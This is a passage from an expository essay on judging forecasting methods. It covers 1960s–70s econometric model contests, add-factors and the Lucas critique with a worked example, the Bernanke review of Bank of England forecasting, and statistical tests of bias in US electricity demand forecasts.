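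Cooper's summary covers 33 variables or groups of variables, and the autoregression was the best forecaster of 18 of them on new data. This result is stronger than the count suggests, because the autoregression was compared each time with the best of up to seven models, and nobody in 1961 could have known which model that would be. The autoregression was best for about 30 percent of the spending items in the national accounts, about 90 percent of the income items and nearly all prices and financial variables. Some models forecast particular variables better, such as Fromm's for investment in plant and equipment and the Wharton model for inventories.

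Cooper also tested for structural change. For each equation, he divided the sum of the squared errors over the 20 new quarters by the mean squared error from the fitting period. If nothing has changed, the result should be near 20, or about 1 per quarter. Cooper counted anything above 31.4 as structural change, because chance alone should produce a result that high only 5 percent of the time. The OBE model's equation for durable goods other than cars scored 2,708. Most equations for consumption, fixed investment, employment, taxes and finance failed the test, while most price equations passed.

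Some of these failures were unsurprising because Congress had changed tax rates during the period. Cooper also found no clear link between an equation's stability and the accuracy of its forecasts, so structural change cannot fully explain the models' poor results.

Charles Nelson (1972) tested a larger model that the Federal Reserve had developed with academic economists. Armstrong lists Nelson's test among the studies in which extrapolation from past values beat ex post econometric forecasts. Stephen Goldfeld, a Princeton economist, got a better result from one version of the Federal Reserve's model. Its typical error in forecasting real GNP one quarter ahead was about $3.5 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for an autoregression, although the two figures covered different periods.

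### Forecasting further ahead

Goldfeld had built one of the seven models Cooper compared, and his comments appear in the same volume as Cooper's paper. He thought Cooper had re-estimated the models too mechanically. Cooper had included the Korean War years in the data for models whose builders had left those years out, and had turned a half-yearly model of changes into a quarterly model of levels. He had also dropped the original treatment of inflation from Goldfeld's own model. These are serious complaints, because the models Cooper tested may not have been the ones their builders made.

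Goldfeld objected mainly to the one-quarter horizon. An autoregression starts from the latest figure, so its error has little time to grow in one quarter, but few people need a forecast that short. McCarthy thought that most institutions planned four to eight quarters ahead. Goldfeld therefore compared average errors in forecasts of real GNP over longer horizons, using the OBE team's results for 1955 to 1966.

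| Quarters ahead | Autoregression's error ($ billion) | OBE model's error ($ billion) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 6.93 | 3.58 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 9.55 | 4.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 11.39 | 4.92 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 13.17 | 5.42 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 14.43 | 5.82 | 0.40 |

The autoregression's error quadrupled as the forecast horizon lengthened from one quarter to six, while the model's grew only about two and a half times. On these figures, the model was more accurate at one quarter and much more accurate at six.

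But the two methods used very different information. The autoregression used only the last two values of GNP before the forecast began. The OBE model used the actual values of its outside inputs for all six quarters, including government purchases and exports, which are themselves part of GNP. The team had also fitted the model to data from the same years. Green and colleagues say they chose one equation, for manufacturers' unfilled orders, because it performed better over that period, which is the kind of persistence that worried Friedman.

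The OBE figures also include an automatic correction, a mechanical form of add-factor, which adjusts each equation based on its recent errors. Without it, the ratio is 0.86 at one quarter and 0.41 at six. The correction therefore accounts for much of the model's lead in the short run but almost none of it later.

Cooper replied that results from the fitting period were not an adequate test. He ran the Friend–Taubman model on eight quarters of new data, from 1961 to 1962. Its error ratio for real GNP was 1.36 when it forecast one quarter at a time and 2.11 over a longer horizon, when it built on its own earlier forecasts. Cooper acknowledged that a test of one model out of seven was only suggestive.

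Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *Sample Period Simulations and Mechanical Ex Post Forecasts*, came closer to the test needed to resolve the dispute. They fitted a version of the OBE model to data up to 1965 and ran it on later quarters, still using the actual values of the outside inputs. For real GNP a year ahead, the model's error was 0.61 percent and the same-change rule's was 2.55 percent, a ratio of about 0.24. Goldfeld was right that comparing forecasts only one quarter ahead could hide a large advantage for the model.

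But the same model forecast GNP in current prices less accurately than the same-change rule at every horizon, although its year-ahead error in the fitting period had been less than half the rule's. It also forecast unemployment less accurately than both the no-change and same-change rules at almost every horizon.

GNP in current prices is real GNP multiplied by the price level. The model's best year-ahead forecasts were off by about 2.5 percent for current-price GNP but only 0.6 percent for real GNP, so most of the error must have come from prices. This sign that the model handled inflation badly was in print by 1974, but anyone who judged the model only by real GNP would have overlooked it.

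### Is the test of the model or of the forecaster?

Clients buy ex ante forecasts, and in practice these contained a great deal of human judgement. *An Analysis of the Forecasting Properties of U.S. Econometric Models* (Evans, Haitovsky and colleagues, 1972) describes how economists using the Wharton and OBE models guessed the outside inputs and adjusted individual equations by hand. If the first run gave a result they found unreasonable, they might change the inputs or the adjustments. They also worked midway through the first quarter of the forecast, when early reports on employment and consumer prices were already available. Evans had made his first forecasts in 1963 without adjusting any equations, which the paper attributes to "a certain naivete".

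For this reason Evans and colleagues called an unadjusted model a "straw man". Goldfeld cited their argument that forecasts made in advance, with guessed inputs and hand adjustments, often beat the same model run afterwards with the true inputs. This argument defends the forecasters better than it defends their models. If an economist's adjustments improve a forecast more than knowing the true inputs does, much of the accuracy may come from the economist. It would be more useful to compare the same forecasters working with and without the model.

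There was some evidence that the models helped. Cooper mentions a paper by Adams and Evans reporting that the Wharton model's ex ante forecasts had been more accurate over five years than several judgemental forecasts by leading business economists. But Evans was one of the model's builders, and the forecasters being compared were different people with different skills.

Ex post tests remain useful because an ex ante record mixes several kinds of error. Suppose two forecasts both put GNP $10 billion too low. One forecaster guessed the wrong tax policy, but the model would have given the right answer with the correct one. The other guessed every input correctly but had a faulty model. Their published records look the same, and only a rerun with the true inputs can distinguish them. A rerun can also expose a forecast that was right only because a wrong guess canceled an error in the model.

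Such reruns require good records. Evans and colleagues looked for quarterly models with a reasonably long history of real forecasts. The models' owners also had to have kept the exact equations, inputs and adjustments, and be willing to share them. The researchers expected to find many such models, but only the Wharton and OBE models qualified.

### What the experts believed

In late 1975, Armstrong sent a questionnaire to 56 econometrics experts at leading universities and forecasting firms, asking specifically about ex ante forecasts. Twenty-one completed it, and another eight returned it saying they lacked the expertise. Of those who completed it, 95 percent thought econometric methods more accurate for short-term forecasting. The average confidence of the 21 was about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and nobody answered below 3. Those who rated their own expertise highest were the most likely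 to say that the methods were significantly better.

Armstrong's review of published ex ante forecasts covered 16 comparisons. The econometric method won six, tied three and lost seven. None of the wins was statistically significant, but one of the losses was significant, in a study of stock control for military helicopter parts.

Some of the rivals in these comparisons were human forecasters. Against extrapolation, the rival closest to a naive benchmark, the econometric method won four comparisons, tied two and lost four. Armstrong included only studies with a competent rival, which mainly meant leaving out those where the alternative was the no-change rule. This made his review a tougher test than Christ's.

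The survey was a small convenience sample, so it cannot show what share of econometricians held this view. Those who replied may also have favored the methods more than those who did not reply. Even so, the near-unanimous view of 21 specialists is hard to reconcile with such an even record.

Armstrong's results were more favorable to econometric methods at longer horizons, where they did better in all three studies he found. He also noted several studies in which combining econometric forecasts with other kinds gave better results than either alone. A model that forecasts less accurately than a simple rule can therefore still contain information that the rule lacks.

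He asked the same experts whether more complex econometric methods forecast better than simpler ones, and 72 percent thought so. In 11 direct tests, the simpler method did better in seven and the more complex one in four. These results are little evidence about large economic models, since most of the tests involved tasks such as predicting students' grades or choosing employees. The larger models did better in the only test that concerned GNP, but the difference was not tested for significance.

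### Who sets the terms

The choice of test had a large effect on which method did better. Cooper's one-quarter horizon favored the autoregression, while the OBE team tested its model over the fitting period, which favored the model. Yet the team insisted in its comment on Cooper's paper that the proper test was prediction outside that period. Both sides could defend their choices because nobody had agreed on how to test the forecasts before the results came in.

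Armstrong complained that the econometricians who discussed Cooper's paper put much effort into showing how to improve the models' forecasts and none into improving the extrapolations. This is a little unfair to Goldfeld, who wrote in a footnote that the autoregressions should have the same corrections as the models, although he expected the models to benefit more. Armstrong had a strong view himself, so to guard against bias he had two assistants classify a sample of the studies without knowing his hypothesis. They agreed with him in almost every case.

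The OBE team proposed that a body such as the National Bureau of Economic Research, which had published the papers, should organise future contests. Before building their models, the model-builders would agree on the years of data to use, which quantities each model had to explain for itself, and how to correct for recent errors. Nobody would then have to rebuild the models to compare them, as Cooper had.

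## Tracking repairs and drift: econometric models in the 1970s

A forecaster's published forecasts can stay reasonably accurate while the model behind them gets worse, because the forecaster corrects the model by hand before publishing. To judge the model, an outsider has to look at these corrections, called add-factors. Large add-factors that keep growing are a warning sign, and so are coefficients that change whenever economists re-estimate them on new data. In the 1970s, the equations linking inflation to unemployment showed both signs.

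### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Other economists soon applied the idea to prices, and the downward-sloping line relating inflation to unemployment became known as the Phillips curve. It described the United States fairly well in the 1950s and 1960s. Governments also seemed able to choose a point on the curve, accepting higher inflation in return for lower unemployment. The prediction that 4 percent unemployment would come with 4 percent inflation described one such point.

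Edmund Phelps (1967) and Milton Friedman (1968) warned that the choice between inflation and unemployment would not last. Suppose workers expect stable prices and accept a wage rise of 2 percent. If prices then rise by 4 percent, labour has become cheaper and firms hire more of it. But once workers expect 4 percent inflation, they ask for 6 percent, and the advantage disappears. Unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, the rate when inflation matches expectations. A government that wants to keep unemployment below the natural rate has to keep inflation ahead of expectations, so inflation must keep rising.

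From 1970, inflation and unemployment often rose together. Inflation reached 12 percent in December 1974 and unemployment reached 9 percent soon afterwards, according to *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015). Economists could attribute many of the bad years to special factors. *An Empirical Assessment of "New Theories" of Inflation and Unemployment* (McNees, 1978) lists distorted wages in 1970, price controls in 1972 and the oil shock in 1974. Each explanation was plausible, but a curve relating inflation to unemployment is of little use for planning if it needs a new explanation every other year.

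Friedman and Phelps's rival theory accounted for 1970 and 1972 without special factors, but in its simple form it could not explain the path of inflation and unemployment in 1973–75, or why inflation did not slow further during the recovery. It also had trouble explaining the early 1960s, when inflation was steady although unemployment was higher than anyone's estimate of the natural rate. Economists could raise the estimate for those years, but then the theory could not explain 1954 and 1959.

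Historians disagree about how many economists had believed in a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Goutsmedt (2017), in *Stagflation and the crossroad in macroeconomics*, cites James Forder's argument that the belief was not deeply established in the 1960s, and that critics of the decade's policies largely constructed the story afterwards. Lucas and Sargent insisted that the model builders had put the prediction of such a trade-off at the centre of their advice. They also conceded that the models could not be blamed for the erratic course of policy.

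### Repairs to the Federal Reserve's model

Backhouse and Cherrier (2019), in *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling*, used letters and memos to reconstruct how economists built and repaired one of the large models. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, developed the model between 1966 and 1970 with academics led by Franco Modigliani of MIT and Albert Ando of the University of Pennsylvania. The Fed wanted forecasts quickly, while Modigliani and Ando wanted to settle an argument with Milton Friedman over how much the money supply mattered.

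The Fed-MIT-Penn model had weak spots from the start. In December 1967 Ando reported that it had run without exploding, meaning its simulated values had not shot off to absurd levels. But the equation for rents was so poor that the team had left it out. A colleague working on wages "ran into all sorts of trouble", and the economist who supplied the equation for the general price level was not satisfied with it. Wages and prices were the parts of the economy that models would get badly wrong a few years later.

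Some repairs made to reduce simulation errors also changed the model's policy advice. In March 1968 Frank de Leeuw of the Fed found that simulations tracked the data better when consumer spending depended less on current income and more on past income. Modigliani was surprised to see current income disappear from some of the equations, because he had a theoretical reason for including it. With the revision, government policies took effect more gradually, and a dollar of public spending raised output more than a dollar of tax cuts did.

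The model builders expected to keep making repairs. A memo on maintenance said that as new data arrive "some equations in the model begin to drift", and gave three possible reasons. Institutions may change, the statistics behind a variable may come to measure something slightly different, or the theory behind the equation may be unsatisfactory. Routine maintenance can deal with the first two, while a faulty theory requires a different equation and perhaps a different model. But all three produce the same run of errors, and an add-factor removes those errors whatever their cause.

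The builders also had doubts about their forecasts. Ando told the council that funded the project that he was not optimistic about short-run forecasting with the model. Edward Gramlich, who led the work at the Fed with de Leeuw, admitted in 1969 that the model's forecasts "left something to be desired". Lyle Gramley, a senior Fed economist who supported the project, would not trust it for forecasting. None of them thought this was a reason to give the model up, since they valued it mainly for tracing how interest rates and taxes affect the economy. But it is harder to check whether a model gets those effects right than to check a forecast.

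Other economists criticised the repairs in print. In 1972 Robert Gordon described the Brookings model, another large model of the period, as "almost devoid of theory" after years of changes to make it track past output. His comment appeared in the same conference volume as Cooper's comparison of seven models with an autoregression. Gordon had a higher opinion of the Fed's model, which had considerable research behind it.

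Customers were happy to pay for repairs, since a model that can be adjusted is more useful to a business that wants to forecast next year's sales. Commercial forecasters added hundreds of hand corrections to their models, and Arnold Kling, a former Fed economist, thought most clients cared more about the judgement in those corrections than about the models. One of the firms, Data Resources, sold for more than $100 million in 1979.

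### The Lucas critique in numbers

In a paper that circulated in 1973 and was published in 1976, Robert Lucas explained why hand corrections might hide a serious problem. He argued that a change of policy alters people's behaviour, and with it the equations economists use to predict the policy's effects. He later made the same argument, now called the Lucas critique, with Sargent.

A small invented economy shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that inflation follows the rule

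inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment)

where all the figures are percentages. Each point of unemployment below 5 percent adds half a point to inflation. Suppose also that people expect 0.4 of last year's inflation. That is a sensible habit while unemployment moves randomly around 5 percent, because a burst of inflation then tends to fade, and on average 0.4 of it remains a year later.

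A modeller who studies this economy will find that

inflation = 0.4 × last year's inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment)

The equation fits well, and the modeller uses it to predict what happens if the government holds unemployment at 4 percent. Starting from zero, inflation rises to 0.5 percent in the first year, 0.7 in the second and 0.78 in the third. It levels off at about 0.8 percent (0.5/0.6), the rate that equals 0.4 times itself plus 0.5. The modeller reports that the country can keep unemployment at 4 percent permanently, with inflation of 0.8 percent.

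But at that point people expect only 0.3 percent inflation and get 0.8 percent, every year. Sooner or later they will notice that their guesses are always too low. Suppose that they start to expect all of last year's inflation instead of 0.4 of it. The rule then becomes

inflation = last year's inflation + 0.5

and inflation rises by half a point a year for as long as the government keeps unemployment at 4 percent. After ten years it is 5.8 percent. If people learn to expect the yearly increase as well, it rises faster still.

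The table covers the first five years after people change their habit. The modeller keeps the old equation but starts adding last year's error to each forecast. All figures are in percentage points.

| Year | Actual inflation | Old equation's forecast | Equation's miss | Add-factor | Miss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
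| 3 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

A client who sees only the corrected forecasts finds a small, steady error and has no reason to worry. The trouble shows in the add-factor, which grows every year, so forecasters should keep the raw output and the corrections separately. Evans and colleagues looked for such records and found that few forecasters had kept them.

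With its add-factor, the old equation predicts next year's inflation tolerably well, but its estimate of how low unemployment affects inflation in the long run is completely wrong. Lucas accepted that the big models forecast well in the short term, but he argued that this success reflected the forecasters' judgement and was not evidence for the theory in the equations.

More data from before the policy change would not have helped the modeller, because the coefficient of 0.4 was correct for that period. But the example assumes that people change their habit fairly quickly. If they had kept it, the modeller's advice would have been right. Whether people in the 1970s changed how they formed expectations is an empirical question, as Lucas and Sargent agreed.

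### Errors outside the fitting period

In June 1978 the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston held a conference called "After the Phillips Curve". Lucas and Sargent attacked the models there, and Stephen McNees, an economist at the bank, presented evidence on how the models and their rivals had performed.

McNees used results that Robert Gordon had published in 1977. Gordon had fitted his own price and wage equations to data up to mid-1971 and then checked them against the following years. The table gives typical errors in percentage points at an annual rate.

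| | Price equation | Wage equation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting period, to mid-1971 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Later data, to 1976 | 2.4 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Forecasts published at the time | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Fitting period, after refitting to 1976 | just over 1.0 | about 0.6 |

The price equation's post-sample error of 2.4 percent was nearly two and a half times its error in the fitting period. To test whether this could be chance, McNees compared the squares of the two errors. The ratio was about 5.8, and a ratio above roughly 2 is very unlikely if nothing has changed. The test was also lenient, because Gordon had altered the equation in 1975 and already knew about some of the events it had to predict.

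When Gordon refitted the equations to include the bad years, their errors fell almost to their 1971 level. But the old equations had also fit well before they failed, so a good fit was no reason to trust the new ones. McNees found the same uncertainty about most of the large models in use in 1978. They could reproduce the inflation of the 1970s closely, but their builders had revised them after seeing it. He asked whether economists had learned something from the decade, "or do we just think we have learned something?"

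Gordon's price equation predicted far too much inflation over 1971–76, whereas the large models became known for predicting too little after 1973, as the old equation does in the invented economy. The coefficients in Gordon's equation had clearly failed to hold, but people becoming aware of inflation does not obviously explain an error in that direction.

Another model-builder, Ray Fair of Yale, had mixed results. His model forecast prices better than an autoregression at every horizon from two quarters onwards. At two years, its error was 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the autoregression. But the autoregression forecast wages better at every horizon, even though the model was given the true values of its outside inputs.

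McNees then tested a model from one of the critics, Thomas Sargent. In 1973 Sargent had combined the natural rate with rational expectations, the assumption that people make the best possible use of the information they have. His theory implied that nobody could forecast unemployment better than by extrapolating from its past values, so his model was an equation that predicted unemployment from three of those values. Sargent had invited rivals to a forecasting "horse race", and McNees held one for 1970 to 1977.

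| Quarters ahead | Sargent's equation | Four published forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.0 |

The errors are in percentage points of unemployment. The published forecasts came from three commercial services and a survey of forecasters. Sargent's equation was about as accurate as these forecasts one quarter ahead but less accurate at every longer horizon.

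The forecasting services had adjusted their models by hand. McNees also compared Sargent's equation with an earlier, unadjusted model of Fair's that used only information available at the time. For forecasts a year ahead, the error was 1.1 points for Fair's model and 1.3 for Sargent's equation, a difference McNees thought too small to be conclusive. The two comparisons cover somewhat different years and different models, but they suggest that much of the forecasters' lead came from their judgement.

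Sargent's equation also shows a limit of checking for drift. When McNees re-estimated it with data up to 1977, its coefficients had not changed significantly, yet it still forecast poorly beyond one quarter. Stable coefficients show that an equation still describes the same pattern, but that pattern may not help much with forecasting.

### The case for the models

In a 1982 letter to the economist Stanley Fischer, Lucas distinguished the question of whether changes in people's behaviour made the models unreliable for judging policy from the question of whether such changes had caused the bad forecasts of the 1970s. The letter appears in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, in which Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues trace how Keynesian economists replied. Keynesians, who included most of the model-builders, had a good answer on the forecasts and a less complete one on policy.

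The modellers blamed their forecast errors mainly on supply shocks. Lawrence Klein fed different shocks into the Wharton model and found that a change in taxes or public spending produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, while a jump in food or fuel prices raised both. Otto Eckstein tried seven possible causes of stagflation in the Data Resources model, including looser monetary policy and the end of price controls, and only the energy crisis reproduced high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. On this view, the equations were sound, but the modellers had left out things that had hardly mattered before.

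These experiments show that a model of the old type could produce stagflation. They are weaker evidence about what actually caused it, because the modellers already knew what had happened and relied on the equations under dispute. Inflation had also begun to rise in the late 1960s, well before the oil shock of October 1973. Goutsmedt cites a 1974 calculation in which Fed economists, using their own model, attributed 25 percent of the rise in consumer prices between 1971 and 1974 to price shocks and another 15 percent to the fall of the dollar, which leaves 60 percent for other causes.

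Still, Lucas and Sargent had not shown that changing expectations caused the bad forecasts. Fischer told Lucas that he knew of nobody who had made "the empirical connection" between the critique and those forecasts. Benjamin Friedman of Harvard, who replied to Lucas and Sargent at the conference, asked them to name the models they meant and examine those models' records.

Younger Keynesians tested Lucas's argument about policy by looking for the change in behaviour he had described. Alan Blinder tested whether the effect of past inflation on current inflation had shifted, and found no significant change in data from 1955 to 1987. In the invented economy, this test would mean looking for the moment when 0.4 becomes 1. Robert Gordon and Stephen King found a break in 1967 in how the Fed managed the money supply, but none in their inflation equation. Olivier Blanchard examined the years after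 October 1979, when the Fed under Paul Volcker abruptly tightened policy. The Phillips curve in the Data Resources model barely moved, at least until 1982, although an equation for interest rates shifted as Lucas would have expected.

Blinder concluded that the critique was "absolutely correct" in principle but that the effect it described was often too small to matter in practice. The tests partly support him, but a few years of data can easily miss a real change. Bennett McCallum also objected that people may not have believed Volcker's promises, in which case they had no reason to change their behaviour yet. Modellers had also rebuilt their inflation equations before most of these tests were done, so the stability of the repaired versions doesn't vindicate the earlier ones, which had predicted 4 percent unemployment at 4 percent inflation.

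Robert Solow, who summed up the conference, gave the standard models "a B and some a B minus" and saw nothing in their record "that suggests suicide". In *Solow's Choice*, the economist Paul Romer finds this hard to reconcile with how soon academic economists stopped working on the models. He suspects that the models' complexity put researchers off as much as their errors did. Fair's model had 97 equations, and few doctoral students wanted to spend a thesis refining one of them. If Romer is right, the fact that academics stopped working on the models is not good evidence that the models forecast badly.

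Officials had a more practical reason to keep the models: they had no replacement yet. Frank Morris, the president of the Boston Fed, told the conference that he had lost much of his confidence in the models. But he understood Lucas and Sargent to be promising a replacement in ten years, when he would be close to retirement. The Fed's model grew from about 70 behavioural equations to 124 by 1985, and the Fed kept it until 1995. That growth was progress only if the additions predicted anything new, a test for repairs that a later section discusses.

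### How long the responses took

The community did respond to its warnings, but at very different speeds.

| Signal | Date | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phelps and Friedman argue that the trade-off cannot last | 1967–68 | The Fed's model includes a natural rate | 1974 |
| Lucas's critique circulates | 1973 | Blinder publishes the first econometric reply | 1979 |
| Oil prices jump | October 1973 | Klein has a version of his model with more detail on supply | mid-1975 |
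| Tests find shifting coefficients in the Fed and Michigan models | 1974 | Most serious wage and price equations have been rewritten | by 1978 |
| Gordon reports his equations' post-sample errors | 1977 | He refits them to data up to 1976 | 1977 |

When modellers responded quickly, they added a variable or re-estimated a coefficient, which they could do without changing how they worked. They took about six years to answer objections to their treatment of expectations, and the Fed did not adopt a model with rational expectations until the 1990s. Part of the delay was reasonable. The natural rate was a new and contested idea in 1968, and economists could hardly test for a change in behaviour until they had some years of data from after the change.

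Goutsmedt and colleagues suggest another reason for the timing of the replies to Lucas. In 1977 his critique came up in the House of Representatives and in two Wall Street Journal articles, and it began to threaten the Keynesians' influence on policy. Volcker's change in monetary policy in 1979 then gave them an event they could use to test it. If this is right, economists had known the argument for years before the Keynesians had a strong incentive to check it.

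### Forecast failure at central banks today

The model that replaced Fed-MIT-Penn lets the Fed's staff choose what to assume about how people form expectations. They can assume that people foresee what the model predicts, or that people extrapolate from the past, and then compare the results. From the comparison, the staff can see when their advice depends on the assumption, though not which assumption is true. In the invented economy, the modeller would have seen at once that the answer of 0.8 percent held under only one of the two.

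The Bank of England's forecasts failed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, much as models had in the 1970s. Energy prices jumped, and the Bank seriously underestimated the effect on British inflation, which it at first expected to be temporary. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* attributes this to too much faith in "anchored" expectations, the idea that people keep expecting low inflation even when prices are rising fast. This resembles the assumption that misled the modeller in the example, because the evidence for it came from years of low inflation.

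In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His remit covered forecasting under big shocks and structural change, according to Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data*. He reported on 12 April 2024 that the Bank's main model had "significant shortcomings". Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* describes the published forecast as a mixture of staff projections and the views of the committee that sets interest rates, and suggests that possibly nobody fully believed the forecast. Such a mixture makes the model hard for outsiders to judge, just as an add-factor does.

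Bernanke made 12 recommendations, including that the Bank overhaul its main model and put less weight on a single central forecast. Capital Economics' *Bernanke puts the boot in, but BoE won’t project interest rates* reported that he also advised replacing the Bank's fan charts, which show a widening band of possible outcomes around that forecast, with alternative scenarios. Unlike a fan chart, a scenario can show what happens if a particular assumption fails, for example if workers start to demand higher wages to keep up with prices. The Bank welcomed the review and promised an update on its plans by the end of 2024.

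Some economists thought Bernanke had not gone far enough. *The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, collected responses from economists who follow the Bank of England. One of them, Robert Wood, called the review "a huge missed opportunity". The discussion continued in 2026 with an article in the International Journal of Forecasting, *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*.

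In January 2025, *Forecasting for monetary policy* reported a formal evaluation, which found that the Bank's inflation forecasts had been accurate relative to common benchmarks despite large recent errors. This is a fair defence of the forecasters, since an unforeseen energy shock will also cause large errors in forecasts from simple rules. It is a weaker defence of the model that Bernanke criticised, because the Bank's forecasts already included the staff's and the committee's judgement.

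## Telling bad luck from a broken method: forecasts of electricity demand

An unforeseen shock can ruin a forecast made with a good method, so one large error is weak evidence that the method has failed. A pattern of errors is better evidence. If a method is sound, its errors should be no larger than its users expect, and its forecasts should not be consistently too high or too low. In the 1970s, electricity planners' forecasts in the United States erred in the same direction year after year.

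Demand for electricity grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, but by only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Over ten years, demand nearly doubles at the first rate but rises by only 29 percent at the second. Most utilities were unprepared because they forecast demand by extending a trend line, without accounting for the economy or the price of electricity.

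The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which utilities had formed after blackouts in 1965, published a ten-year forecast every year from 1974 by adding up its member utilities' forecasts. For more than a decade, each new forecast showed slower growth than the one before. *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993) includes a chart of the decline from 1977 to 1987, marking growth rates of 5.7, 4.7, 3.4 and 2.5 percent a year. On a graph of demand, the successive forecasts spread out like the ribs of a fan, and economists called them the NERC fan.

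According to *What if Elasticity is Changing?* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2017), utility executives at first thought the drop in sales during the oil crisis was a blip. That was a reasonable view of one bad year after decades of steady growth, but it became harder to defend with each cut to the demand forecasts.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Nobody could fully check the 1974 forecast until the mid-1980s, but a new forecast came out every year, and the revisions gave earlier evidence about whether the method was working.

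Suppose a planner forecasts that a region will need 100 units of electricity in 1985, and knows that next year's data will change the forecast to either 90 or 110. If the two are equally likely, 100 is the right forecast today. If 90 is three times as likely as 110, the average is 95, and the planner should publish 95 now. In symbols, let F(t) be the best forecast of demand Y that anyone can make from the information I(t) available in year t. Then

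F(t) = E[Y | I(t)], and therefore E[F(t+1) − F(t) | I(t)] = 0

where E[ · | I(t)] means the average over everything that might happen, given what the forecaster knows in year t. The average expected revision is zero. A planner who expects to cut the forecast next year should already have cut it.

This rule allows revisions of any size. A good forecaster may have to revise a forecast heavily after an oil embargo, but should not be able to predict the direction of that revision a year ahead.

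Utilities may forecast high on purpose, because a blackout does more harm than a spare power plant. That could explain why their forecasts tend to be too high, but not why they keep lowering them. If a planner adds the same safety margin every year, it raises the old and new forecasts equally and doesn't affect the difference between them.

The comparison should use forecasts for the same year, such as the 1974 and 1975 editions' forecasts for 1983. NERC's ten-year window moved forward annually, so a lower growth rate could partly reflect dropping an early year and adding a later one.

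### Counting the cuts

The simplest way to judge a run of forecast cuts is a sign test, which counts upward and downward revisions and ignores their size. If a cut and a rise are equally likely each year, the chance of n cuts in a row is (1/2)^n.

| Year | Cuts in a row since 1974 | Chance if cuts and rises are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 1979 | 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 1983 | 9 | 1 in 512 |
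| 1987 | 13 | 1 in 8,192 |

These odds apply to someone who was looking for cuts from the start. For an analyst who would have been equally struck by a run of rises, the chance of five in a row doubles to 1 in 16. Someone who searches the records of 32 forecasting bodies can expect to find about one with five straight cuts by luck alone.

The test also assumes that cuts and rises are equally likely, which is a stronger assumption than a zero average. A forecaster might have an 80 percent chance of cutting the forecast by 1 unit each year and a 20 percent chance of raising it by 4. The average revision is zero, so the forecaster is doing nothing wrong, but five cuts in a row have a 33 percent chance of happening and nine in a row have a 13 percent chance. For this to explain the NERC fan, the long run of cuts would have to end in an occasional large rise. Hudson found that when rises finally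 came, after 1987, they were small.

Finally, the test assumes that revisions are independent, an assumption that fails badly when an analyst counts companies instead of years. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compared the forecasts of 12 utilities in the western United States with actual demand up to 2014. All but one had overestimated the growth in energy use. If their errors were independent, the chance of so many overestimates would be about 1 in 315. But all 12 had gone through the recession that began in 2008, so that one shock may explain their errors. The stronger evidence of a broken method is that the utilities kept overestimating growth even after they had lowered their forecasts, because most of them expected a quick recovery.

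### Adding up the errors

A sign test gives a tiny cut the same weight as a large one. The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, also uses the size of each error. It can detect a small, persistent bias that no single error would reveal.

To look for forecasts that are too high, the analyst subtracts actual demand from each year's forecast and divides the result by the standard deviation of the method's usual errors. The analyst then subtracts an allowance, commonly 0.5, and adds the remainder to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero so that a few good years cannot offset later errors. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, usually 4 or 5.

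The following errors are invented, and the threshold is 4.

| Year | Error (standard deviations) | Error minus 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.1 |

The alarm sounds in year 8, although no error is larger than 2 standard deviations and the error that triggers it is smaller than 1. The total was last at zero in year 2, which suggests that the trouble began around year 3, so the analyst should look for something that changed around then.

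A lower threshold catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of observations before an alarm:

(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)

Here d is the true shift in the average error minus the allowance, and b is the threshold plus 1.166. With an allowance of 0.5, the formula gives these averages:

| Threshold | Observations before a false alarm | Observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
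|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |

An analyst who watches for errors in both directions will get false alarms twice as often. But the test still detects the shift much sooner than a rule that reacts only to an error above 3 standard deviations, which takes an average of 44 observations.

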